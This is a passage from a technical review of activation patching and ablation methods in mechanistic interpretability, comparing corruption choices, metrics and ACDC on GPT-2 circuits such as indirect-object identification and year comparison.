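| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
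| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10); 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

They found most of these heads by path patching, which inserts a head's output from another sentence into a clean run but lets it affect only chosen later components. The other sentence had three unrelated names. They started with the heads that directly affect the logits, then looked for the heads that affect those, working back to the early layers. The reference circuit was therefore found with counterfactual prompts, which may bias any comparison in favour of swapped tokens.

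The S-inhibition heads carry two signals: where the repeated name first appeared, and which name it was. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into clean runs. Reversing both signals changed the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Reversing only the position gave −0.99, and reversing only the name gave 1.77. A simple sum fits these results with a mean error of 7% of the clean value:

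logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. Similarly, t is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for the reversed one, and 0 when the name is unrelated.

Two classes of attention heads complicate the search for the circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The negative name movers lower the right answer's logit, which may keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. Without them, the circuit's mean logit difference rises from about 3.1 to 4.07.

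A negative head lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which doesn't always hurt performance. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and finds one active negative head, 19.1. This head seems to lower the subject's logit directly, which helps the model choose the indirect object.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small fails on some IOI prompts, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% from Wang and colleagues is how often the model ranks the correct name above the other name in the prompt, whereas accuracy presumably requires the correct name to rank above every other token.

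### Noise or a swap on the second "John"

Zhang and Nanda used 500 IOI prompts and corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject. For the swap, they replaced it with the indirect object, giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose correct answer is John. For noise, they perturbed that token's embedding. They then restored the output of one head at a time, at all token positions, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

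| Metric | Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Swap | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
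| Probability | Noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The effect of changing the corruption depends on the metric. Under logit difference, noise and swapped tokens give the same list of heads, except that 3.0 appears only with noise. Under KL divergence, noise misses heads 8.10 and 9.9, which the swap finds, and marks 0.10 as harmful. Under probability, noise misses the same two heads, adds 3.0, and marks both 0.10 and 11.10 as harmful, while the swap marks neither.

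Head 3.0 is a duplicate-token head, so detecting it is correct. After the swap, the sentence still repeats a name, now "Mary". Noise disguises the second "John", so the model may no longer detect any repetition. If part of 3.0's output signals only that some name has repeated, noise destroys that part but the swap leaves it unchanged. The constructed example with heads A and B shows the same distinction between constant and varying information.

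Head 0.10 is a more serious problem because noise gives its effect the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues found that 0.10 helps the model. When they removed the other two duplicate-token heads from their circuit, the mean logit difference was 1.66 with 0.10 and 0.60 without it. Zhang and Nanda attribute the reversal to noise disrupting the head's normal attention pattern.

The lists make this disagreement between metrics look larger than it is, though. With noise, head 0.10 also had a negative effect on the logit difference, but it was too small to count as a detection. A head that just meets the threshold can have almost the same effect as one that just misses it.

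Agreement may be closer under logit difference because noise damages more than the choice between the two names. On clean prompts, Mary's average probability was 0.481, and John's must have been small. If noise had only evened out the two names' probabilities, Mary's would have been about 0.25. It fell to 0.129, so the model probably also became less likely to produce either name. Unlike the other two metrics, the logit difference cancels out this shared loss.

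Zhang and Nanda point out that every head they detected belongs to the published circuit. But across all six combinations they detected only nine of its 26 heads, missing two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. They conclude that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### How probability hides harmful heads

The clearest interaction in the table is that swapping tokens misses the negative name mover 11.10 only when the metric is probability. This happens because probability cannot fall below zero.

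After the swap, Mary's average probability is 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The mean effect over all heads is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so a harmful head counts as detected only if its effect is −0.027 or below, which means removing about nine tenths of Mary's remaining probability. Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022, so it goes undetected even though restoring it removes almost three quarters of that probability.

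After noise, Mary's probability is 0.13, so it has further to fall. If we treat the averages as if they came from a single prompt, a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a drop of about 1.3 in log-odds. The same drop from 0.13 would leave 0.04, a loss of 0.09, which is four times as large. Noise has an advantage here only because it is the weaker corruption on this metric.

Zhang and Nanda tested the explanation with a stronger corruption that Wang and colleagues had used for path patching. It replaces all three names with unrelated ones, for example turning "John and Mary … John" into "Alice and Bob … Carol". The probability of the original answer then falls to 0.0005. Neither negative name mover was detectable using probability, but both were still detectable using logit difference. This supports their advice to avoid probability, and means a stronger corruption can make a map less informative when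 the metric has a lower bound.

### Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead

Zhang and Nanda then repeated the experiment on another 500 sentences, but left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary". For the swap, they replaced these with two unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". For noise, they added it to the embeddings of the two original names.

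Under logit difference, noise and the swap now returned the same heads, with all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) as helpful and both negative name movers as harmful. Under KL divergence, both corruptions returned the three name movers and no harmful heads. The results differed only under probability, where noise returned all three name movers and the swap returned just 9.9. No S-inhibition head appeared in any of the six combinations of corruption and metric.

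With logit difference as the metric, the choice of which tokens to corrupt affected the list of heads much more than the choice between swapping names and adding noise. With swapped names, changing which tokens were corrupted removed four heads from the list and added two. Switching from a swap to noise on the second "John" added only one head.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that different choices of token trace different information, as do different choices of counterfactual name. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", restoring a clean S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, and the name they need to copy is still in the prompt. When "Alice and Bob" replace the original names, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, so steering the name movers to the right position would only make them copy "Bob". The restored activation has to contain "Mary" itself to bring the name back, as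 the name movers' outputs do.

Corrupting only the second "John" makes the previous-token heads almost impossible to find. These heads act at the token after the first "John", which comes before the corrupted token, so their clean and corrupted activations there are identical. Restoring the clean activation therefore changes nothing, whether the researcher uses noise or a swapped token.

The detection rule probably also contributes to the difference, because its threshold depends on the strongest heads. Suppose that four of the 144 heads have an effect of 0.30, three have an effect of 0.08, and the rest have none. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.050, so the threshold is 0.11 and the three weaker heads go undetected. If the four strong heads lose their effect, the threshold falls to about 0.025 and the three weaker heads pass it, although their effects have not changed. Something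 similar may have happened to heads 9.6 and 10.0. When the S-inhibition heads have much larger effects, an individual name mover may fall below the threshold, especially because other heads do the same job.

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of token where the task allows it. This seems right, and the results also suggest reporting effect sizes, since a list of detected heads doesn't show whether a missing head had no effect or narrowly failed the test.

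### Predicting a later year

In a second task, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. On average, GPT-2 assigned 81.7 percentage points more total probability to years after the start year than to the remaining years.

Hanna and colleagues found a circuit of seven attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. To test the circuit, they gave it the normal prompt while the rest of the model received a version with the start year changed to 01, as in "1701". The model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

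Zhang and Nanda used 300 prompts of this kind. They either replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01 or added noise to that token's embedding. They then restored one attention head at a time. The table lists the heads that helped.

| Metric | Corruption | Heads in the published circuit | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 01 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 7.10, 9.1 | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4 |
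| Probability | 01 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| Probability | Noise | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11 |
| KL divergence | 01 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11 |

In the text, Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as "extremely noisy" and say that the two corruptions share little except heads 7.10 and 9.1. But in their table, both corruptions also find 10.4 under logit difference and 6.9 under KL divergence.

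Noise also matches the published circuit better than their description suggests. With probability or KL divergence, it recovers five of the seven heads, while 01 never recovers more than four, even though Hanna and colleagues used 01 to find the circuit, which should favour 01. But with logit difference, noise recovers fewer of the heads than 01. Noise also finds more heads outside the circuit, and it marks several heads as harmful that 01 doesn't: 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 under logit difference, and 5.9 and 7.6 under at least one of the other metrics. With 01, the only harmful head is 10.7, under KL divergence.

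In two of the noise experiments, head 6.1 appears harmful under logit difference but helpful under the other two metrics. At least one of these labels must be misleading about what the head does for the task.

The version of logit difference used here may be partly responsible. It adds up the logits of all years above the start year and subtracts those of all years below it. For a start year of 32, there are 67 endings above and 32 below. A head that adds 0.1 to the logit of every two-digit number would raise the metric by 3.5 without helping the model choose between them. For a start year of 80, the same head would lower the metric by 6.1. These shifts largely cancel over many start years, but they add variation that the logit difference between two names doesn't have.

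### Whether 01 is a symmetric replacement

Zhang and Nanda's claim that their swapped prompts have the same distribution as clean ones cannot be true of 01, because every corrupted prompt has 01 as its start year, while clean prompts have many different start years. Hanna and colleagues also drew start years only from 02 to 98, so 01 never appears in their clean prompts. They left out the lowest usable year so that every prompt would have at least one wrong answer.

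A sentence about a war that began in 1701 is still ordinary text, so 01 keeps one of the main advantages of a swap over noise. But it isn't interchangeable with the original in the way that "The Colosseum" and "The Eiffel Tower" are, so reversing the roles of the prompts would give a different experiment.

The answers aren't symmetric either. The IOI swap turns the right answer into the wrong one, but every year after 1732 is also after 1701, so all the correct answers to the clean prompt remain correct for the corrupted one. The corruption works because GPT-2's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, as Hanna and colleagues found. With 1701, the model presumably gives higher probabilities to years up to about 1720, which are wrong for a war that began in 1732. For a war that began in 1705, the same corruption should change the output little, leaving little for a patched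 head to restore. The results for 01 therefore probably depend more on prompts with late start years.

A random start year would look more symmetric but would often cause no errors. If 60 replaces 32, the model will favour years above 60, all of which are also above 32. The probability of correct years might even rise. A replacement has to be lower than the original to cause errors, and 01 is lower than every start year in the data. The asymmetry comes from the task itself, so Zhang and Nanda's choice seems reasonable, but they are wrong to claim that it gives identically distributed prompts.

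Using 01 may also change more than the size of the number. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the years, 02 to 09 grouped apart from the rest, and 01 probably belongs with them. If so, a head that responds to the leading zero could show an effect that has little to do with comparing years. Using a low year above 09 instead, and keeping only prompts whose start year is later than that, would help test this.

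### Python docstrings

The third task uses a small transformer with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The prompt contains a Python function with several arguments, followed by a docstring, which is text that documents the function. The docstring describes the arguments one at a time, and the model has to name the next one. The names are random English words, so the model can't guess the answer from what the function does. The model gets 56% of these prompts right.

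Zhang and Nanda took 200 prompts and corrupted the answer where it appears in the function's list of arguments, by replacing it with another random word or by adding noise. They restored each head separately at each token position, a more detailed test than they ran on the other two tasks. They again set the threshold at two standard deviations.

| Metric | Position | Swapped word | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
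| Logit difference | Answer in the list of arguments | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit difference | Last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.0, 3.6, 3.7 |
| Probability | Last token | 3.0, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 |
| KL divergence | Last token | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 appear at the last token in all six combinations and typically have the largest effects. Earlier work on this circuit found that these two heads move the answer to the end of the prompt, so their role is similar to that of the name movers in IOI. As with "Alice and Bob", the corruption removes the answer from the prompt, and the heads that copy the answer are the easiest to find.

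In IOI with the second "John" corrupted, heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 also appear in every combination of corruption and metric, as do heads 7.10 and 9.1 in the year task. All of these belong to the published circuits, so a head that appears in every combination is probably a real part of the mechanism. But keeping only such heads would discard 22 of the 26 in the IOI circuit and five of the seven in the year circuit, so agreement is much less useful for ruling heads out.

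Most of the extra heads in the docstring task come from noise combined with logit difference. Besides the heads in the table, this combination detects two early-layer heads at other positions and four harmful heads at the last token, for a total of 14 detections, compared with seven for the swapped word. With KL divergence, noise adds only heads 2.2 and 3.5, and with probability it adds none.

In the docstring task, noise and swapped tokens agree perfectly under probability but disagree on 13 detections under logit difference. The pattern was reversed in IOI with the second "John" corrupted, where they agreed best under logit difference, with one disagreement, and worst under probability, with five. Zhang and Nanda's general preference for logit difference is well supported for finding harmful heads, but using that metric doesn't make results from noise match those from swapped tokens. The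 agreement under probability in the docstring task isn't necessarily a strength, because probability detects only two heads there, which leaves very little room for disagreement.

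## How each replacement pushes activations off-distribution

On the IOI task, patching with noise on the second "John" failed to identify name mover head 9.9 under two metrics and gave head 0.10 the wrong sign. A corruption is meant to remove information, but it may also damage the components that process it. If it does, the patching map partly shows which activations repair the damage. To distinguish this repair from the restoration of the removed information, we have to examine the activations in the corrupted run.

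### Name movers under noise and under a swap

Name mover heads copy the name they attend to, so their attention shows which name they will promote. Zhang and Nanda found that, averaged over 500 clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" kept the pattern but swapped the names, so the heads attended mainly to "John", the right answer to the new sentence. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave "Mary" 0.26 and the first "John" 0.21.

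Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. After the swap, this recovered the whole effect (a normalised logit difference of 1.04), but after noise it recovered only about half (0.49). The name movers' attention also returned nearly to normal after the swap but not after noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise sends corrupted information to the name movers by other routes, which the restored heads can't correct.

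Head 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly. Its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappears under noise.

Zhang and Nanda call all this "tentative evidence" that noise puts the model off-distribution, but some of it is weaker than it looks. A model that is working normally but can't tell which name is repeated should divide its attention about evenly between the two, so the split into 0.26 and 0.21 is what we'd expect if noise had only removed information. The drop in total attention to the two names, from at least 0.58 on clean prompts to 0.47 under noise, is slightly stronger evidence, but an ordinary sentence without a repeated name might show the same drop.

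The vanished pattern in head 0.10 has the same benign explanation, because a head that detects duplicates should lose its pattern when there is no recognisable duplicate. The harm from restoring the head's clean output is harder to explain. The head computed that output with its attention intact, so disrupted attention can't be the whole reason. Either the noised output happened to help the model, or later components process a correct signal poorly when the activations around it are noisy.

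The restoration result is the best evidence of the three. If components simply added up, as in the additive model used earlier for MLPs, the S-inhibition heads would recover the same fraction under both corruptions. Normalisation does not explain the gap. If the swap exactly reverses the clean logit difference of 3.56 and noise reduces it to zero, restoring the same heads gives a final logit difference in favour of "Mary" of about 3.8 after the swap (a fraction of 1.04) but only about 1.7 after noise (0.49).

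### Strength or distribution shift

The swap changes the output probability of "Mary" more than noise does, but noise moves the input embeddings further. The swap leaves "Mary" with a probability of about 0.03, compared with 0.129 under noise. If the coordinates of token embeddings vary independently with standard deviation σ, two unrelated embeddings in d dimensions lie about σ√(2d) apart, while noise at the usual level moves an embedding by about 3σ√d, or 2.1 times as far. The true ratio is probably higher because two first names are more alike than two random tokens.

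Distance matters even when every prompt is ordinary text. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied how much a component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on prompt a but component M keeps its value from prompt a′. The interaction is

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

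which equals the effect of inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run minus the effect of restoring the clean activation in the corrupted run. If the output is a smooth function of the residual stream, they prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ(M)‖ × ‖δ(B)‖ × (maximum curvature)

where δ(M) is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output and δ(B) is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. In six IOI heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion as they moved the patched activation step by step from its clean value to its counterfactual one.

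They also ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three unrelated names. Both counterfactuals are normal English sentences, so a large change of prompt can make heads depend heavily on their neighbours without any abnormal input. A large amount of noise might also have this effect because of its size, so the gap between 1.04 and 0.49 doesn't show which property of the noise is responsible.

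An experiment that separates them needs a corruption that removes the same information as noise but leaves ordinary text. One candidate is to replace the second "John" with a third name:

| Second "John" becomes | Ordinary text | Recognisable repetition | "Mary" still in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Yes | Yes, of "Mary" | Yes |
| "Carol" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "John" plus noise | No | Probably not | Yes |

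In "When John and Mary went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", either John or Mary is a sensible answer. The researcher would measure the name movers' attention on this prompt, restore the S-inhibition heads and compare the recovery with the 0.49 measured under noise. A similar recovery would suggest that the missing repetition accounts for most of the gap, while a recovery near 1 would suggest that the noise does.

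To control for strength, the researcher would repeat this at several noise levels and compare each with the "Carol" prompt at the same fall in logit difference. They would need to match distance separately, because noise that lowers the logit difference as much as the "Carol" prompt does may move the embeddings by a different amount. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method of moving an activation in small steps would work here too. If noise still blocks recovery when both strength and distance match, distribution shift is the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues' corruption with three unrelated names is strong and uses ordinary text, but it can't serve as a substitute in this test because it removes the name that the name movers must copy.

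Zhang and Nanda trace the worry about off-distribution inputs to earlier research on feature attribution, which ranks the parts of an input by their importance to a prediction. They cite Hooker and colleagues (2019) and Hase and colleagues (2021), among others. A common test of a ranking is to delete the top-ranked pixels or words and measure how much accuracy falls. But an image with grey patches is unlike the training images, so the patches themselves may lower accuracy, even if the pixels they cover are unimportant. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the model on the altered images. Circuit researchers can't do the same, because a retrained model may no longer contain the mechanism they want to study.

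### Zeros and averages

Zero ablation has a problem that noise does not: its result can depend on how we write down the model's weights. Suppose that we add a constant vector c to everything a head writes and subtract c from the bias of its layer:

A(x) → A(x) + c, and b → b − c

Adding a constant c to a head's output and subtracting it from the bias leaves their sum in the residual stream unchanged on every prompt, so the model is the same in every respect that matters. GPT-2 allows this change because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a constant added to its value vectors passes straight through to its output. Zero ablation, however, gives different results for the two versions. If a head writes 4 along some direction on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, and the bias is 0, zero ablation leaves 0 in the stream. With c = −5, the head writes −1 or 1 and the bias is 5, so zero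 ablation leaves 5. Mean ablation leaves 5 in both versions, and resample ablation also gives the same result in both.

This supports Wang and colleagues' objection that zero is an arbitrary value. Some heads may often produce outputs close to zero, in which case zero ablation changes little. But if a head's outputs cluster far from zero, zero ablation moves them a long way in an arbitrary direction.

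An average avoids this dependence on the weights, but it may not resemble any of the values averaged. For example, a head might write the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius r. The average over all days is the centre, which lies at distance r from every day, while neighbouring days are only 0.87r apart. A later component that reads the day from the angle would get no meaningful angle. If the outputs filled the whole disc, the centre would be an ordinary value, so the damage depends on the shape of the data as well as on the averaging.

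Averages are also short. For any set of outputs,

‖mean of A‖² = mean of ‖A‖² − total variance of A

so the replacement is never longer than the typical (root-mean-square) output, and is shorter whenever the outputs vary. This affects the model's normalisation, which responds to the length of the residual stream.

These arguments describe what can happen, but how much it matters for real heads has to be measured. Li and Janson's learned constant provides one benchmark. Like the values used in zero and mean ablation, it carries no information about the prompt, so any extra loss under those methods compared with the learned constant comes from the inserted value rather than from the missing information.

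### Normal activations in abnormal combinations

Resample ablation inserts only values that the component produces on some prompt, but the rest of the model is still processing a different one. On a normal IOI sentence, the duplicate-token heads and the S-inhibition heads both signal the same repeated name. If a researcher replaces only the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence that repeats "Mary" instead, the residual stream contains signals about both names, a combination that may not occur on any single prompt.

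Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a general version of this. For example, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge of a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They show that every such exchange stays within a set of activations only if the set contains all combinations of the values its coordinates can take. The only convex shapes that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the axes. The same reasoning applies if each "coordinate" is the whole output of a head. Heads read from the same stream, so their outputs are correlated, and some combinations will not occur in normal use.

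A combination of values that never occurred before isn't necessarily harmful. Grant and colleagues describe two correlated variables where the rest of the network uses only the sign of the second. Replacing a high value of the second with a low one can create such a pair, but the behaviour doesn't change if the sign stays the same. More generally, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any displacement v with Wv = 0 doesn't change that layer's result.

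Another of their examples is more troubling. An output is computed from four numbers as

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and on normal inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the first two terms cancel and the model really decides using h₃ and h₄. One prompt gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Now insert the second prompt's value of h₂ into the first. The result is (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1, exactly the output of the other prompt. An experimenter would conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although it has no influence in normal use. Grant and colleagues think such perfectly balanced pairs are unlikely in practical models, so this is a warning about how to read a successful patch and not an estimate of how often one misleads.

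*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related problem with patches that exchange only one direction of an activation. That direction can combine a disconnected direction, which varies between prompts but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which affects the output but hardly varies between prompts. The patch then adds half of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which changes the answer.

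The IOI circuit may be an example involving whole heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. If we take the clean value to be about 3.56, replacing every head leaves roughly −0.1, almost no preference between the names, while replacing only the circuit leaves about −1.2, a preference for "John", the wrong name. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards "John" when it isn't. Mixing heads from two prompts thus did more damage than taking them all from one. This is consistent with the abnormal combination itself causing harm, but we would also see it if the remaining heads had always favoured "John" and the circuit normally outweighed them.

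### Measured distance from normal activations

Grant and colleagues compared altered activations with natural ones for three methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with an approximation that combines learned features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to exchange between prompts. The researchers measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to turn it into another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

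The paper did not measure Gaussian noise, zero ablation or mean ablation, so its results don't rank the five corruptions. It also stresses that a large distance doesn't make a method invalid. In a small synthetic network, however, DAS directions that produced larger distances in training worked less well on held-out classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy.

Distance looks much less useful for judging an individual patch. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes an experiment with hidden pathways planted in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off again, so they knew which interventions gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

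Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these false successes. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success lies further from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine one, with 0.5 expected from guessing. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so false successes usually lay *closer* to natural activations than genuine ones. On subject–verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can change the model's choice through a planted pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one. That depends partly on how sensitive they made the pathways, and a natural hidden pathway might behave differently. Still, the result shows that being close to natural activations doesn't guarantee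 that an activation is trustworthy.

One alternative is to rerun the intervention while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, with an AUROC from 0.82 to 1.00. It did poorly in the larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, with an AUROC from 0.39 to 0.70.

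Liu and Chen also applied the test to the original models, with nothing planted. They used counterfactual patching, replacing the whole residual stream at one token with the stream from a paired prompt. In every model and task, none of the successful replacements depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. For mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did. The test can detect such dependence in an unmodified model, or at least something that looks like it. When they barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from using the main direction of variation and the direction it had first learned, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement exceeded the threshold.

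This is reassuring for counterfactual prompts, but the test has limits. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of false successes that worked through abnormal combinations of individually normal neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a disturbance of attention like the one Zhang and Nanda saw in the name movers. It didn't include noise, zeros or means, the replacements most suspected of pushing activations off-distribution.

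### How later components respond to an ablated one

Ablating a component can also change what later components do. Wang and colleagues observed this in the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the models hadn't learned to compensate by being trained with parts disabled.

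Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on general text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They define

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

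Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length before the model computes its logits. If ablating a head shortens the stream, S falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. With no other components responding, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δ(direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

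Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It exceeded 1 on 90.66% of tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The geometry suggests this order, since a resampled output keeps a normal length, an average is shorter and a zero vector has no length. In another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been helping, and only normalisation could have compensated there. Across models, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values and consider the figure rough.

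They argue that ablated states "may be impossible to achieve on *any* input" and recommend either freezing the normalisation factor at its clean value or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the factor removes the artefact but applies a value computed for one stream to a different stream, so the resulting state is still unnatural.

Other self-repair could be part of the model's normal computation. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron is following its usual response to the head, so this compensation isn't evidence that the ablation broke anything. It still makes the head look less important than its direct effect would suggest.

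Two studies of the IOI circuit's backup heads got different results. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages and looked for heads whose direct effect was then large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided averages because no input produces them. They used outputs from a sentence with unrelated names and measured each head's full effect on the logit difference. When they replaced the name movers, head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup, and 11.2 went from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were replaced. The studies used different replacements and different measures, so it is unclear whether the averages caused the difference in results.

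## ACDC with counterfactual activations and with zeros

In the experiments so far, researchers patched one component or one window of layers at a time and then decided what belonged in the circuit. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) makes thousands of these decisions. For each one, it replaces the value carried by an edge and compares the model's output with and without the replacement, so the choice of replacement value affects every step of the search. Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm with activations from counterfactual prompts and again with zeros. On language models, ACDC generally recovered more of the circuits that other researchers had found by hand when it used counterfactual activations. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros and did badly with counterfactual activations.

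### Pruning a model edge by edge

The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts, a graph of the model and a threshold τ. Let G be the full model and H the subgraph that remains at a given moment. To run H, the researcher gives the model a clean prompt x but makes every edge outside H carry the activation it had on the corrupted prompt x′. ACDC then works as follows:

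1. Start with H = G and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and temporarily replace the activation on that edge with its value on x′.
3. Delete the edge for good if KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ, averaged over the prompts. Otherwise put it back.
4. Move to the next node, and return H when no nodes are left.

To use zeros instead, the researcher sets every deleted edge to 0 and changes nothing else.

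In the constructed example with heads A and B, if ACDC used the fall in D instead of KL divergence and a threshold of 1, it would delete B when replacing activations with counterfactual ones and keep both heads when replacing them with zeros.

Step 3 compares each candidate with the current subgraph rather than the full model, so the damage from many small deletions can add up, and the order in which ACDC visits candidates can matter. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads each write 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them does. When ACDC uses zeros, it deletes whichever head it reaches first, because the other one keeps the output at 1. It then has to keep the remaining head, so it returns half of the true circuit.

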